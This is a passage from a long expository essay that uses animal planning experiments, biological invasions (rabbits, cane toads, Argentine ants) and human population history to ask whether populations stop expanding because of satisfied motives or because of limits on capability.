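Brea and colleagues simulated birds with hunger, a memory for what they had hidden and when, and simple learning rules, but no ability to imagine the future. One rule makes a bird slightly more inclined to store food at a site each time it is hungry there. After a few hungry mornings in the same compartment, such a bird stores food there without expecting another hungry morning. The simulated birds reproduced the main findings of 28 published experiments, including Raby's. A rival model that planned by replaying past events did no better.

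That shows that the jays' behavior can be explained without planning, but it doesn't rule planning out. The researchers also adjusted the model's settings separately for each experiment, which makes a good fit easier to get. A single set of settings could not account for the large differences between experiments.

*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) repeated the scrub-jay breakfast experiment with another species and did not find the effect. Brea and colleagues suggest that six birds may have been too few. With groups as small as those in the real experiments, their artificial birds reproduced the most important statistical results only about half the time, compared with 85 to 90 percent for groups ten times as large. The Canada jay result is therefore weak evidence that the species does not plan. By the same reasoning, the positive result with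 eight scrub-jays needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### Monkeys, apes and crows

The best-known test with monkeys used thirst. Eating dates makes squirrel monkeys thirsty, and the experimenters took away the monkeys' water and returned it sooner if they had chosen the smaller of two helpings. The monkeys learned to take the smaller one, although they were not yet thirsty. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, count this as a success, while rats and rhesus macaques appear to have failed similar tests. They add that critics doubt whether even the successes involve humanlike foresight, and that some findings have not replicated. After making the choice many times, the monkeys could simply have learned which helping turns out better.

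Apes have kept tools for later use. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) cites an experiment in which bonobos and orangutans chose suitable tools and stored them for up to 14 hours. According to *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024), chimpanzees and orangutans in another experiment sometimes chose a tool they could use later over an immediate reward. But Davies and Clayton object that these studies did not rule out simple association, since a tool that has brought food before may become attractive in itself. Apes also prepare poorly for larger tasks. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (Musgrave, Koni and colleagues, 2023) mentions captive apes that made fewer than two tools on average when the task ahead called for at least eight.

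New Caledonian crows have passed a stricter version of this test, designed jointly by Clayton and Suddendorf, who disagree about whether animals can plan. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed the crows an apparatus with food in it, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows picked the right tool over food they could eat at once, and over tools that had earned them more rewards in the past. Davies and Clayton consider this among the strongest evidence of planning in any animal.

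The tool experiments are weaker evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because a crow that chooses a tool probably wants the food already. They show that an animal can pursue a present want through a delay, but not that it can act for a want it doesn't have yet. A zoo chimpanzee that piled up stones before opening time and threw them at visitors later in the day is stronger evidence, if he was calm while he collected them. But he is a single animal, and nobody controlled what he had learned.

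Observations in the wild have the same weakness. Adult chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo fished for termites with 143 probes, 120 of which they had brought with them rather than made or found at the nest. Musgrave and colleagues assumed that the chimpanzees were already hungry for termites when they set out. The direction of a male orangutan's last long call before he settles for the night partly predicts where he will travel the next day. Van Schaik and colleagues found median angles of about 50 to 70 degrees between the directions of call and travel until four o'clock the following afternoon, compared with an average of 90 degrees if the two were unrelated. The plan evidently lasts overnight, but the male may already have wanted to go that way the evening before.

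Boyle and Brown also point out that even an animal that does think about tomorrow might be using general knowledge ("this room has no breakfast") rather than imagining itself there, and no one has found a way to tell from behaviour which it is doing. This matters less for the question of expansion, since either kind of thought could keep a fed animal gathering.

How far ahead animals can look matters much more, and none of the positive results here extends much beyond a day. If a scrub-jay can act on tomorrow's hunger, the strict hypothesis is false, but h in the example above rises only from 0 to 1, which would give the jay a reason to gather food for two days but not for a hundred.

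### How far a goal can reach

In 2019, the biologist Michael Levin introduced a term for this kind of limit, the *cognitive light cone*, which is the span of space and time that an agent's largest goals can cover. In physics, a light cone is the region that a signal from an event can reach, but Levin's version concerns goals, not sight or physical influence. A bacterium acts on the concentration of sugar around it over a few minutes. A dog can pursue something across a neighbourhood and over a longer time, and a person may work for results on another continent or after their own death.

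Levin's cone separates how far a want reaches from how strong it is. A starving animal may want food more intensely than an investor wants money and still take only what it can eat today. The cone covers space as well as time, so an animal that can't represent the next valley has no reason to try to occupy it, though its young may wander into it.

The cone is not yet a well-developed scientific measure. None of the experiments described here measured the size of any animal's cone, and it would be easy to overestimate it from their results. A nutcracker's stores feed it for months, but if the bird only wants to hide the seed in its beak, its goal covers a few seconds and a patch of soil. It is also unclear whether a larger cone would lead to more expansion. The reindeer of St Matthew Island might have spared some lichen if they had foreseen the winter, although other reindeer would have eaten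 any that one animal left.

A short planning horizon is best classed as a limit on capability. An animal that can't represent next winter will still be hungry when winter comes, and will work hard for food then. It is already disposed to eat in January, but that disposition can't affect what it does in October. An animal that knew about the winter and didn't care would instead have a bounded motive.

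When food becomes easier to get, an animal with a short horizon behaves like one with a bounded motive. The animal with h at 0 took one unit whether the gathering cost was 0.1 or 0.01, just as Agent A took 2.3 units at every level of capability. The house cats that left most of their food may have wanted no more, or they may not have connected the full bowl with the next day's hunger. Telling these explanations apart would require lengthening an animal's horizon without changing its appetites. The jay experiments come closest, by teaching a bird what the next morning will be like, but their results are still disputed.

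## What happens when a species is carried beyond its old limits

When people ship a rabbit to another continent, it keeps the appetites and planning horizon it had at home. But it may escape its old predators and diseases, it meets new competitors, and the seas or mountains that confined its ancestors to one region no longer block it. Introductions therefore come close to the test proposed at the outset, in which capability rises while motives stay the same. If animals stop expanding because they have had enough, an introduced population should level off with food and land to spare, whereas if obstacles stop them, it should grow in numbers and area until it meets new obstacles.

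### Leaving enemies behind

The *enemy release hypothesis* holds that introduced species do well partly because they escape the predators, parasites and diseases of their native range. In 2003 Mark Torchin and colleagues compared the parasites of 26 animal species, from molluscs to mammals, in their native and introduced ranges. Native populations had 16 kinds of parasite on average, and only three of these came along to the new region (Torchin and Mitchell 2004, *Parasites, pathogens, and invasions by plants and animals*). In Innovations Report's *Researchers find invasive species are healthy species*, Torchin adds that about four local parasites also attack the newcomer, so an introduced population has about seven kinds instead of 16.

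A species carried to a new region can lose its parasites in several ways. The founders are few and may, by chance, not carry a given parasite. Some parasites need two or more host species to complete their life cycles, and the other hosts may not live in the new region. Others spread only where hosts are dense, so they die out while the founding population is still small.

Losing parasites does not always help much, because some do far more harm than others. Torchin and Mitchell express the benefit as a difference between two sums. For each parasite species, M is the average number per host and V is the harm each one does:

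release = (sum of M × V at home) − (sum of M × V in the new region)

Suppose an animal in its native range has fifteen mild parasites that each cause 1 unit of harm and one severe parasite that causes 20. If it leaves only the mild ones behind, it loses 94 percent of its parasite species but only 43 percent of the harm. In 2004, Torchin and Mitchell knew of no study that had measured every term in this calculation.

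A later compilation, *How strong is enemy release?* (2023), gathered 691 measurements from plants, animals and algae. In the 311 that compared a species at home and abroad, enemy pressure abroad was 30 percent of the pressure at home. In the other 380, introduced species faced 57 percent as much enemy pressure as their native neighbours. The first figure is the relevant one here because it estimates how much this limit eases when the same species is moved.

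Introduced species do not always escape their enemies. *Gyrodactylus spp. diversity in native and introduced minnow (Phoxinus phoxinus) populations* found about as many species of one group of parasites on introduced minnows as on native ones. *When the novelty wears off*, a review mainly of plants, reports more evidence against enemy release than for it. Invaders often have fewer kinds of disease than at home, but there is little sign that they suffer less damage or perform better than native species. The release may also last only about fifty years, because new enemies accumulate.

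The best evidence comes from experiments that remove a species' enemies in both its native and introduced ranges. When researchers kept fungi and leaf-eating insects off a tropical shrub called soapbush, it grew and survived better in the shaded forests of Costa Rica, where it is native. The same treatment made no difference in Hawaii, where soapbush is invasive and already grows in the shade. For animals, the evidence is mostly correlational. European green crabs were smaller and less abundant where more of them had parasites that stop a crab from growing and breeding. Enemy release is real in some species, but the number of parasites an animal has lost doesn't reliably predict how much its population will grow.

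### The speed of a spreading population

Ecologists can use a population's growth rate and how far its members wander to estimate how fast it should spread after it is introduced. Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, started from the mathematics of a random walk, in which each move is in a random direction.

Let r be the growth rate per head in empty country, and let D, in square kilometres per year, measure dispersal. With random movement, the average squared distance from the starting point is 4Dt after t years. Two things then happen at once. The descendants of the founders multiply by e^(rt), and wandering spreads them out, so that fewer are found at greater distances. At a distance x from the release point, the density is roughly proportional to

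e^(rt) × e^(−x²/(4Dt))

The front is the distance at which the density stays just high enough for people to notice the animals. Growth and thinning cancel there, so rt = x²/(4Dt). Solving for x gives x = 2√(rD) × t, and the front therefore moves at a speed of

2√(rD)

If r is 1 per year and D is 25 km² per year, the front moves 10 km a year. Either r or D would have to be four times as large to double that speed. Crowding behind the front does not slow it, because the animals at the edge are still sparse. A population can therefore stop growing in its oldest districts while its range keeps expanding.

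Under the formula, animals that wander at random and breed where they end up will spread at a steady speed, even if none of them seeks new territory.

Europe's muskrats are a standard test of the formula. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, they descend from five animals that a Czech prince brought back from a hunting trip to Alaska and released near Prague. Sharov (1995), in *Diffusion Models*, dates the introduction to 1905 and gives estimates of 0.2 to 1.1 per year for r and 51 to 230 km² per year for D. From these values, the formula predicts speeds of 6.4 to 31.8 km a year, and the observed speeds were 0.9 to 25.4 km a year. The match is loose, though Sharov considers it good, because the slowest fronts moved at about a seventh of the lowest predicted speed. Something the formula leaves out, perhaps poor habitat, must have slowed them.

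Kot and colleagues (1996) examine two complications. The first is the *Allee effect*: in some species, animals do badly when they are very sparse, for instance because they cannot find mates. This can slow a front, and it can make an introduction fail unless the founders occupy a large enough area. The second is that a few animals may travel much farther than a random walk would predict. Their journeys can start new populations far ahead of the front and make the spread accelerate.

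### Rabbits in Australia

Five domestic rabbits landed at Sydney with the first British settlers in 1788. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports over 90 importations to the mainland before 1859, and at least 30 percent of them had a recorded release into the wild. Most of the resulting populations died out or stayed local. On Christmas Day 1859, 24 rabbits arrived in Melbourne for Thomas Austin, a settler who wanted them for hunting on his estate, Barwon Park. Within three years there were thousands, and in 1865 Austin reported having killed 20,000.

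Rabbits then spread across the continent at about 100 km a year. In fifty years they occupied an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal, the fastest colonisation on record for an introduced mammal.

If 24 rabbits became at least 20,000 in six years, r was at least 1.1 per year, and the population roughly tripled every year. At that rate, it would have reached 200 million after about fourteen years. The news outlet KVIA puts the number of wild rabbits in Australia at 200 million today, more than 160 years after Austin's shipment.

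With an r of 1.1, a speed of 100 km a year would require a D of about 2,300 km² per year. A typical rabbit would then end each year about 95 km from where it started. Few rabbits can have travelled that far, so rare long journeys, some perhaps with human help, probably moved the front forward.

Alves and colleagues sequenced the protein-coding genes of 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia, to find out where the invaders came from. Fifty-seven of those 62 formed a single genetic group that covered thousands of kilometres. They most resembled wild rabbits from south-west England, where Austin's family had caught some of the animals, and their genetic diversity fell with distance from Barwon Park. The other five, from in and near Sydney, descended from separate introductions that had never spread far.

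The reason Austin's rabbits succeeded is less certain. Farmers had been clearing land for pasture and killing predators, which made the country better for rabbits. Alves and colleagues argue that if this had been the only cause, several of the older local populations should have expanded too. They think Austin's rabbits spread because they had wild ancestry. The earlier rabbits were mostly domestic. They were tame, with unusual coat colours and sometimes floppy ears, and would have been poorly equipped to survive in the open. Rabbits had also lived in Tasmania and New Zealand for decades before they became pests there in the 1860s, around the time rabbits with wild ancestry arrived.

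The genetic evidence for a single main origin is strong, but it is less certain that wild ancestry explains the spread, because nobody has shown which wild traits mattered. The lineage might instead have spread across the continent before other lineages could because it started in good country at the right moment. If wild ancestry did matter, the experiment is harder to interpret, because domestic and wild rabbits differ in inherited dispositions such as fear as well as in their surroundings.

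Comparing Austin's rabbits with their relatives in England avoids much of this difficulty. A member of the family recalled that wild rabbits were "by no means common" around their village in Somerset, and that catching six took great trouble. The rest of the consignment was seven hutch rabbits, and the animals probably bred during the voyage. A sudden change in what rabbits want is a poor explanation for how wild stock that was scarce in Somerset contributed to a population that overran a continent.

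In 1950 Australians released a South American virus that was new to the rabbits. Mosquitoes spread it, and it reduced rabbit numbers by over 90 percent, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Within two years, most of the new variants of the virus were less deadly than the original, and the rabbits were evolving resistance.

### How the front selects for faster toads

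Cane toads are native to South America. People took them to Hawaii in 1932 and from there to north-eastern Australia in 1935, hoping they would eat insect pests. The toads then spread west through the Australian tropics at an increasing speed. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* puts their rate of spread at 1 to 15 km a year for the first decades and 55 to 60 km a year later.

Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads*, combined data on 650 toads from 44 radio-tracking studies. At some sites in Hawaii and in French Guiana, which is part of the native range, toads moved less than 10 metres a day on average, compared with more than 200 metres at the invasion front in tropical Australia. Without the measurements from the native range, we could not tell whether the toads at the front had sped up or the ones behind them had slowed down.

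The speed of the front depends on the direction toads move as well as how far they move each night. A toad that moved 200 metres every night would typically be about 4 km from its starting point after a year if it chose its direction at random each night, but 73 km away if it always moved in the same direction. To keep up with a front that advances more than 50 km a year, toads have to travel fairly straight, and Shine and colleagues report that toads at the front tend to keep the same direction night after night.

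The main explanation for the acceleration is *spatial sorting*. Suppose half the toads at the front travel 10 km a year and half travel 20 km, and the young take after their parents. A year later, all the toads at the outermost edge are fast, so they breed with one another. Some of their young are faster still, and these form the edge the following year. This can happen even if fast toads leave no more young than slow ones. Ordinary natural selection also contributes, because the front is uncrowded and toads that breed quickly there leave many descendants.

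Toads raised in laboratories under the same conditions still differed in how far and how straight they moved, depending on where their parents came from. Rare long journeys could also make a front accelerate without any evolution, but they would not explain this inherited difference. *The accelerating anuran* found that toads from the front and the older range also hop differently, even when raised in captivity. Some of the change is therefore in the toads' bodies, and so in their capability.

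But much of the difference is in what the toads are disposed to do. Throughout the species' range, including its native range, some toads sometimes abandon a shelter and travel a long way. At the tropical front, nearly all of them do this whenever conditions allow. Shine and colleagues infer that toads first stopped returning to the same shelters and only later began to move farther each night, because toads throughout north-western Australia change shelters on most nights but travel farthest near the front.

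Selection has strengthened the toads' drive to move in a few decades because there was empty land ahead. A bounded motive may therefore fail to keep a population small after its limits lift. The first toads in Queensland may have had little inclination to travel, but that inclination suited places where travelling gave no advantage. A stronger drive to move does not imply that the toads at the front also want more food.

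The Australian toads came from Hawaii, where toads have remained sedentary. Hawaiian toads never had thousands of square kilometres of suitable land to spread into. The islands are a patchwork of wet and dry slopes, and the porous volcanic soil holds little water, so a toad that leaves a good place risks drying out.

### Argentine ants and the end of a boom

The Argentine ant comes from South America. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* reports that it now lives on six continents. Workers from different nests in the introduced populations seldom fight and may even move between nests. This removes one of the usual limits on ant numbers. Unlike Florida's territorial fire ants, Argentine ants can cover several hectares with closely packed nests.

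Meghan Cooling and colleagues revisited 150 sites in New Zealand with records of the ants. The ants had disappeared from 40 percent of them after surviving for 10 to 18 years, according to *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs*. Many of the remaining populations had shrunk from numerous nests across several hectares to one or two nests in a very small area.

A biologist at a New Zealand research institute objected, in Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011), that colonies often move, that householders and pest controllers poison them, and that surveyors have only a 50 to 60 percent chance of finding ants that are present. The last point is serious because if every site had still had ants and each search had a 60 percent chance of finding them, 40 percent of the sites would have seemed empty, the same share that Cooling's team found.

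A widespread decline is still a more likely explanation for the findings than missed nests, although the 40 percent figure may be too high. A population that covers hectares is hard to overlook, so the surveyors probably missed few ants. Live Science's *Invasive Ants Wave White Flag in New Zealand* also reports that other ants seemed to be recovering where the Argentine ants had declined.

The cause of the decline is unknown, but Cooling's team suspected a disease. Science Media Centre's *Invader ants don't last in New Zealand* explains that the ants are genetically very similar, which would make them vulnerable to the same infections. This similarity may also be why they rarely fight each other, so the trait that helped them expand could have contributed to their collapse.

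Food shortage is another possible explanation. Tillberg and colleagues found that Argentine ants at an invasion front eat mostly other animals, but that the share of animals in their diet falls the longer they occupy a place, until it is lower than in their native range. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* interprets this as a sign that the ants had used up their prey, much as the reindeer of St Matthew Island used up their lichen. Disease and food shortage are both obstacles, and neither explanation requires a limit on the ants' motive to expand.

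### Where the habitat stops a species

Some species stop at the edge of their range because they cannot live beyond it, and others because they have never reached the other side. Researchers test which is true by transplanting individuals past the edge and checking whether they survive and breed. *In search of a general theory of species' range evolution* reports that in about a quarter of the experiments in one review, populations could grow beyond the current boundary. Distance, a barrier or an Allee effect had presumably kept those species out, and these are the species that might spread if people carried enough individuals across. In the other experiments the habitat was probably too poor, though a short trial can miss an unusually good or bad year.

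One experiment moved a mountain primrose both above and below its normal range. *Transcriptome analysis reveals plasticity in gene regulation due to environmental cues* reports that over 85 percent of the plants survived at their usual altitude and below it, but fewer than half survived above it. The plants set about seven seeds each at the two lower sites and four at the highest. They had far fewer flowers at both new sites than at home. The results suggest that harsh conditions set the upper edge of the range, but the cause of the lower edge is less clear. Plants have no appetites, so something other than a satisfied appetite must limit their range.

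Invading species also reach such limits outside experiments. Australia's cane toads also spread south along the coast, but the southern front has advanced less than 10 km a year and has not accelerated. Cold nights seem to slow it, because it moved faster in unusually warm decades. *Growing Industries, Growing Invasions?* (Schulze-Sylvester, Corronca and Paris, 2018) describes Argentine ants that had settled in irrigated vineyards in a dry Andean valley in Argentina. The ants could live wherever growers watered the vines, but they had not crossed the dry shrubland around the vineyards.

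The invasive species that biologists have followed closely began to grow in numbers and area when limits lifted, and their growth slowed or reversed where they met cold, drought, disease or possibly food shortage. None of these populations is known to have stopped expanding because its members were content, though each animal's appetite could still have been satiable throughout.

### The introductions that nobody hears about

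Most introduced species die out or stay local, but people write about the few that become pests, so these cases are not a fair sample of introductions. *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment* reports that over 200 ant species have established populations outside their native ranges, but only 19 appear in an international database of invasive species. The larger count also excludes species that arrived and died out.

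The bias matters especially for the hypothesis of bounded motive. If the members of some species bred less once they had enough, an introduced population would settle in one place, stop growing and attract little attention. Biologists would count it among the introductions that failed to spread. We can therefore learn from famous invaders that many animals expand when they can, but not how common restraint is among other species.

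Sydney's rabbits stayed local for decades. Their domestic ancestry and the forested mountains to the west are more likely reasons than contentment, since rabbits with wild ancestry bred freely elsewhere in Australia. For most local populations, nobody has tested the alternatives to contentment. Researchers could do so by fencing out predators, treating diseases and supplying food. The Yukon and Finnish teams removed some of these limits for hares and voles. If the animals were healthy but their population still did not grow or spread onto empty ground nearby, contentment would become much more plausible.

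## What human technological expansion shows

The rabbits that overran Australia had new land and had escaped their old natural enemies, but their abilities differed little from those of their relatives in Somerset. In humans, the abilities themselves changed. Over the last 70,000 years, or about 2,800 generations, people went from foraging in parts of Africa to farming, mining and burning coal across most of the world. Their inherited appetites have probably changed much less. Human evolution did not stop (many adults can now digest milk, for example), but nobody supposes that hunger or sexual desire grew a thousandfold. This makes humans the closest any animal comes to the test proposed at the outset.

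### How the human range widened

Everyone outside Africa today descends mostly from a small population that left the continent about 50,000 years ago. Other groups had left much earlier but contributed almost nothing to the ancestry of people living today. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) investigated what had changed between the earlier departures and the later one.

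The researchers collected 479 dated layers from archaeological sites across Africa, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, and reconstructed the temperature, rainfall and plant cover at each place when people lived there. They compared two statistical models. In one, people always used the same range of conditions, so the area they could live in changed only when the climate did. In the other, the range of conditions could change too. Because recent sites survive better than old ones, the researchers repeated the comparison 100 times with different samples. The second model fitted clearly better in 91 of them.

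About 70,000 years ago, people began moving further into the forests of West and Central Africa and into deserts. This expansion peaked around 50,000 years ago, when the main dispersal began. A second expansion began about 29,000 years ago, and after it people lived in every region of Africa.

Hallett and colleagues do not credit any single invention. Complex weapons and symbols are older than the change. Water storage, widespread burning of vegetation and a broader diet appear in the record at about the time of the change, but it is unclear which of them mattered. Old sites may also disappear faster in forests than in savannah, which would make the change look larger than it was.

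The finding concerns the area people occupied, and Hallett and colleagues stress that a wider range does not imply a larger population, since deserts support few people. The finding also does not show that people had become more eager to spread. Hallett and colleagues start from the theory that poor land becomes worth settling once the good land is crowded, so crowding would push people outwards even if all they wanted was enough to eat.

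People had reached southern Europe by 46,000 years ago and North America by about 16,000 years ago, according to *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans*. By the start of the present warm period, nearly 12,000 years ago, they lived on every continent except Antarctica.

### Culture that keeps accumulating

People settled such different places mainly by learning from one another. In *cumulative culture*, individuals copy what others do, some improve it, and the next generation starts from the improved version, so a person born in the Arctic can learn to make a parka without having to invent it.

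Some animals seem to do this too. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where earlier herds had died out. At first the sheep did not migrate. Over decades and generations, their seasonal migrations grew longer and they became better at reaching fresh grass higher up the mountains.

Other experiments test whether animals can learn from others something they could not have invented alone, which is one ingredient of cumulative culture. AFP's *Not just humans* (2024) reports on two such studies, one with bumblebees and one with chimpanzees. Fourteen untrained chimpanzees mastered a task that chimpanzees had failed to work out for themselves, and the more they watched the demonstrators, the faster they learned. But cumulative culture also requires improving a skill over many generations,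 and *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* calls the evidence for such culture in animals "limited, circumstantial and contested".

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal cultures accumulate but argue that they eventually reach a limit, while human culture can keep going. They think the other ways parents pass on traits without changing their genes also reach a limit. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives some of their examples. A young leafcutter queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start a new colony, and after millions of years the farmed fungus differs genetically from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs grow more complex and spread between groups.

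Morgan suggests that animals may be limited by how they think about what they are doing. They may struggle to imagine long sequences of actions, or a goal within a goal, such as fetching a pot to cook breakfast. An animal with 20 basic actions would have 400 possible procedures if it could plan only two steps, and about ten trillion if it could plan ten. Nearly all of them would be useless, but the larger number leaves far more room for improvement.

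A finite record cannot show that human culture can keep accumulating forever. Hallett and colleagues describe African archaeology as long periods without change, interrupted by short bursts of innovation. An observer 100,000 years ago might reasonably have concluded that human culture had reached its limit too. But accumulation has since made humans far more capable, whatever its eventual limit.

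### More people or richer people

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would use up any gain in food. If so, better farming before the industrial age should have produced more people and left each of them about as poor as before. Ashraf and Galor tested this prediction across countries in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011).

In their model, L people work an amount of land X with technology A. Each person's income is

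y = (AX/L)^α

where α is between 0 and 1. More people on the same land means less for each. People spend a fixed share γ of their income on raising children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so each adult raises

n = γy/ρ

children. (The model gives each child one parent, so the population is steady when n is 1.) Setting n to 1 gives a long-run income of ρ/γ, which does not depend on technology at all. The long-run population is proportional to AX.

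Suppose α is one half and a better plough doubles A. Income per person rises by 41 percent, and each adult raises 1.41 children instead of one. The next generation is larger, so its income per person is only 19 percent above the old level. In the generation after that, it is 9 percent above. The population eventually doubles, and income per person returns to its old level.

Ashraf and Galor studied population density in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured technology mainly by how long ago each country's people had taken up farming, and land quality by soil, temperature and the share of land suitable for crops. They controlled for latitude, continent and access to water. Because something else might have caused both early farming and dense populations, they ran another test using only the variation in farming dates that they could predict from the number of wild plant and animal species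 suitable for domestication. The link between early farming and population density was stronger in this test.

The data for 1500 cover population in 147 countries but income in only 31. In those 31, a 1 percent longer history of farming was associated with 1.34 percent higher population density and 0.16 percent higher income. Land that was 1 percent more productive was associated with 0.58 percent higher density and 0.04 percent higher income. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero.

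The first comparison is imprecise because it covers so few countries. The data are consistent with farming history having an effect on income as high as about 0.4 percent and an effect on density as low as 0.2 percent. The result for land is clearer because the plausible ranges for its effects on density and income do not overlap.

Worse, nobody knows how many people lived in most countries before 1500. Ashraf and Galor took their figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, shows that much of the atlas is guesswork. McEvedy and Jones gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. They often reported one total for a whole region, so Ashraf and Galor divided it among modern countries by assuming the same density in each. Ashraf and Galor did this for three quarters of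 their countries in the Americas.

Guinnane also points out that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a place's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assumed that advanced farming supported dense populations, a study using the atlas's figures will find that it did.

England has much better records. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wage and population data from 1250 to 1870 to estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600. Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

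This fits Malthus, but population responded slowly to income. A doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. At that rate, a previously stable population would take at least 120 years to double, while the reindeer on St Matthew Island doubled every two and a half years. When productivity began to grow steadily, population grew too slowly to use up all the gains.

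Slow growth can also hide a limit. In *The Invisible Cliff*, Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) modeled farmers settling new land and found a sometimes lengthy period of surplus food, followed by a brief transition to chronic shortage. A visitor during the surplus would see well-fed people and might think the population had reached a comfortable balance when it was still growing.

This evidence suggests that capability limited human numbers before industry, although the English case supports that conclusion better than the worldwide one. It is less informative about motive. In Ashraf and Galor's model, people never stop wanting more children, but populations would also have grown if people had wanted the same number as before and better food had kept more of their children alive.

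### The present scale

Humans and their livestock now make up most of the world's mammals by weight. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes, domesticated mammals about 630 million, wild land mammals about 20 million, and marine mammals about 40 million. In 2025, the same group estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as humans and their livestock combined at the time.

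Humans also take a large share of the world's plant growth. Krausmann and colleagues (2013) estimated this share by comparing what would grow on land without people to what remains after harvests, grazing and the conversion of land to fields and cities. It rose from 13 percent in 1910 to 25 percent in 2005. The population almost quadrupled over the same period, so the amount taken per person fell by roughly half. This was largely because farmers got more food from each hectare.

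Energy use per head rose instead. The scientist Vaclav Smil has estimated energy use in 1800, when most of it came from wood, and the Energy Institute, an industry body, publishes current figures. The comparison is rough because the methods differ.

| | 1800 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.0 billion | 8.2 billion | 8-fold |
| Energy use per head in a year | 20 gigajoules | 72 gigajoules | 3.6-fold |
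| Total energy use in a year | 20 exajoules | 590 exajoules | 30-fold |

The current figure is about 2,300 watts per person, day and night. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the average person uses about 23 times as much energy as their body does.

### Why birth rates fell

Industrial countries have some of the lowest birth rates in the world. If richer people always had more surviving children, as in Ashraf and Galor's model, these countries should have the fastest-growing populations. Global fertility has fallen from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3 now, according to the policy institute IISD, and in more than half of all countries it is below 2.1, roughly the level at which each generation replaces itself.

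The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. In the central projection, the population reaches 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declines. The population keeps growing for decades after birth rates fall because so many people are still young enough to have children.

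The world's population may peak sooner. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports on a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think that global fertility is already too low to replace the present generation and that the population will peak in 2056.

Falling human birth rates look more like bounded motive limiting a population's growth than any other case in animals. Where birth rates are lowest, food is plentiful, few children die, and no predator or territorial rival stops anyone from breeding. Yet satiation alone does not explain the decline well. A person who wanted only two children would have two at any level of wealth, so satiation predicts that family size would stay level as people got richer, but it fell.

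One reason for the fall in birth rates is that children have become more expensive, because parents lose more earnings for each hour of childcare when wages are high. Galor (2004), in *From Stagnation to Growth*, argues that technical progress also raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Falling child mortality contributed too, because parents no longer needed six births to be fairly sure of a few survivors.

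Contraception separately lowers fertility. From 1977, health workers in the Matlab district of Bangladesh brought contraceptives and basic health care to women's homes in about half of 141 villages. Joshi and Schultz found that by 1982 fertility was about 15 percent lower there than in the other villages, and the gap lasted until at least 1996. Many women had evidently been having more children than they wanted because they could not easily prevent it, so greater capability led to fewer births. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children.

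Some people have fewer children than they want. In a 2023 Gallup survey, American adults put the ideal family at 2.7 children on average, while the US fertility rate was about 1.6 births per woman. People's ideal family size may differ from the number of children they plan to have, but the gap suggests that cost, lack of time and lack of a partner, as well as contentment, hold births down.

Low birth rates may also not last. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that rejects much modern technology, have large families. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania counted about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024. Limited land and changing customs will probably slow that growth, but if it continued, there would be eight billion Amish in less than three centuries. If children tend to share their parents' wish for a large family, whether through genes or upbringing,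 that wish will become more common, much as the drive to travel did among cane toads at the front.

### Did foragers want less?

In 1966 the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins proposed that hunter-gatherers were "the original affluent society". People can become affluent by producing a lot or by wanting little, and Sahlins argued that foragers were affluent because they wanted little. They met their needs in a few hours a day and spent the rest of their time resting, talking and visiting.

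Sahlins relied on two main studies. Richard Lee followed a camp of !Kung foragers in Botswana for four weeks in 1964 and found that adults spent about 2.4 days a week, or some 15 hours, getting food. In the other study, people in two small groups in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, spent four to five hours a day getting food in 1948.

Lee's original figure for the !Kung left out the time spent making tools, cooking and doing other housework. When he later added it, the total rose to about 42 hours a week. The Arnhem Land groups were small and included few dependants, and researchers watched them for only a couple of weeks. Some other foragers work much longer for their food. Ache men in Paraguay spent about seven hours a day on it.

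Later comparisons still give Sahlins some support. Dyble and colleagues (2019) recorded how the Agta of the Philippines spent their days and found that those who mainly farmed worked about 30 hours a week, roughly ten more than those who mainly foraged. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich (2019) compared several small societies and found that men worked about 45 hours a week in those least dependent on markets and about 55 in those most dependent on them.

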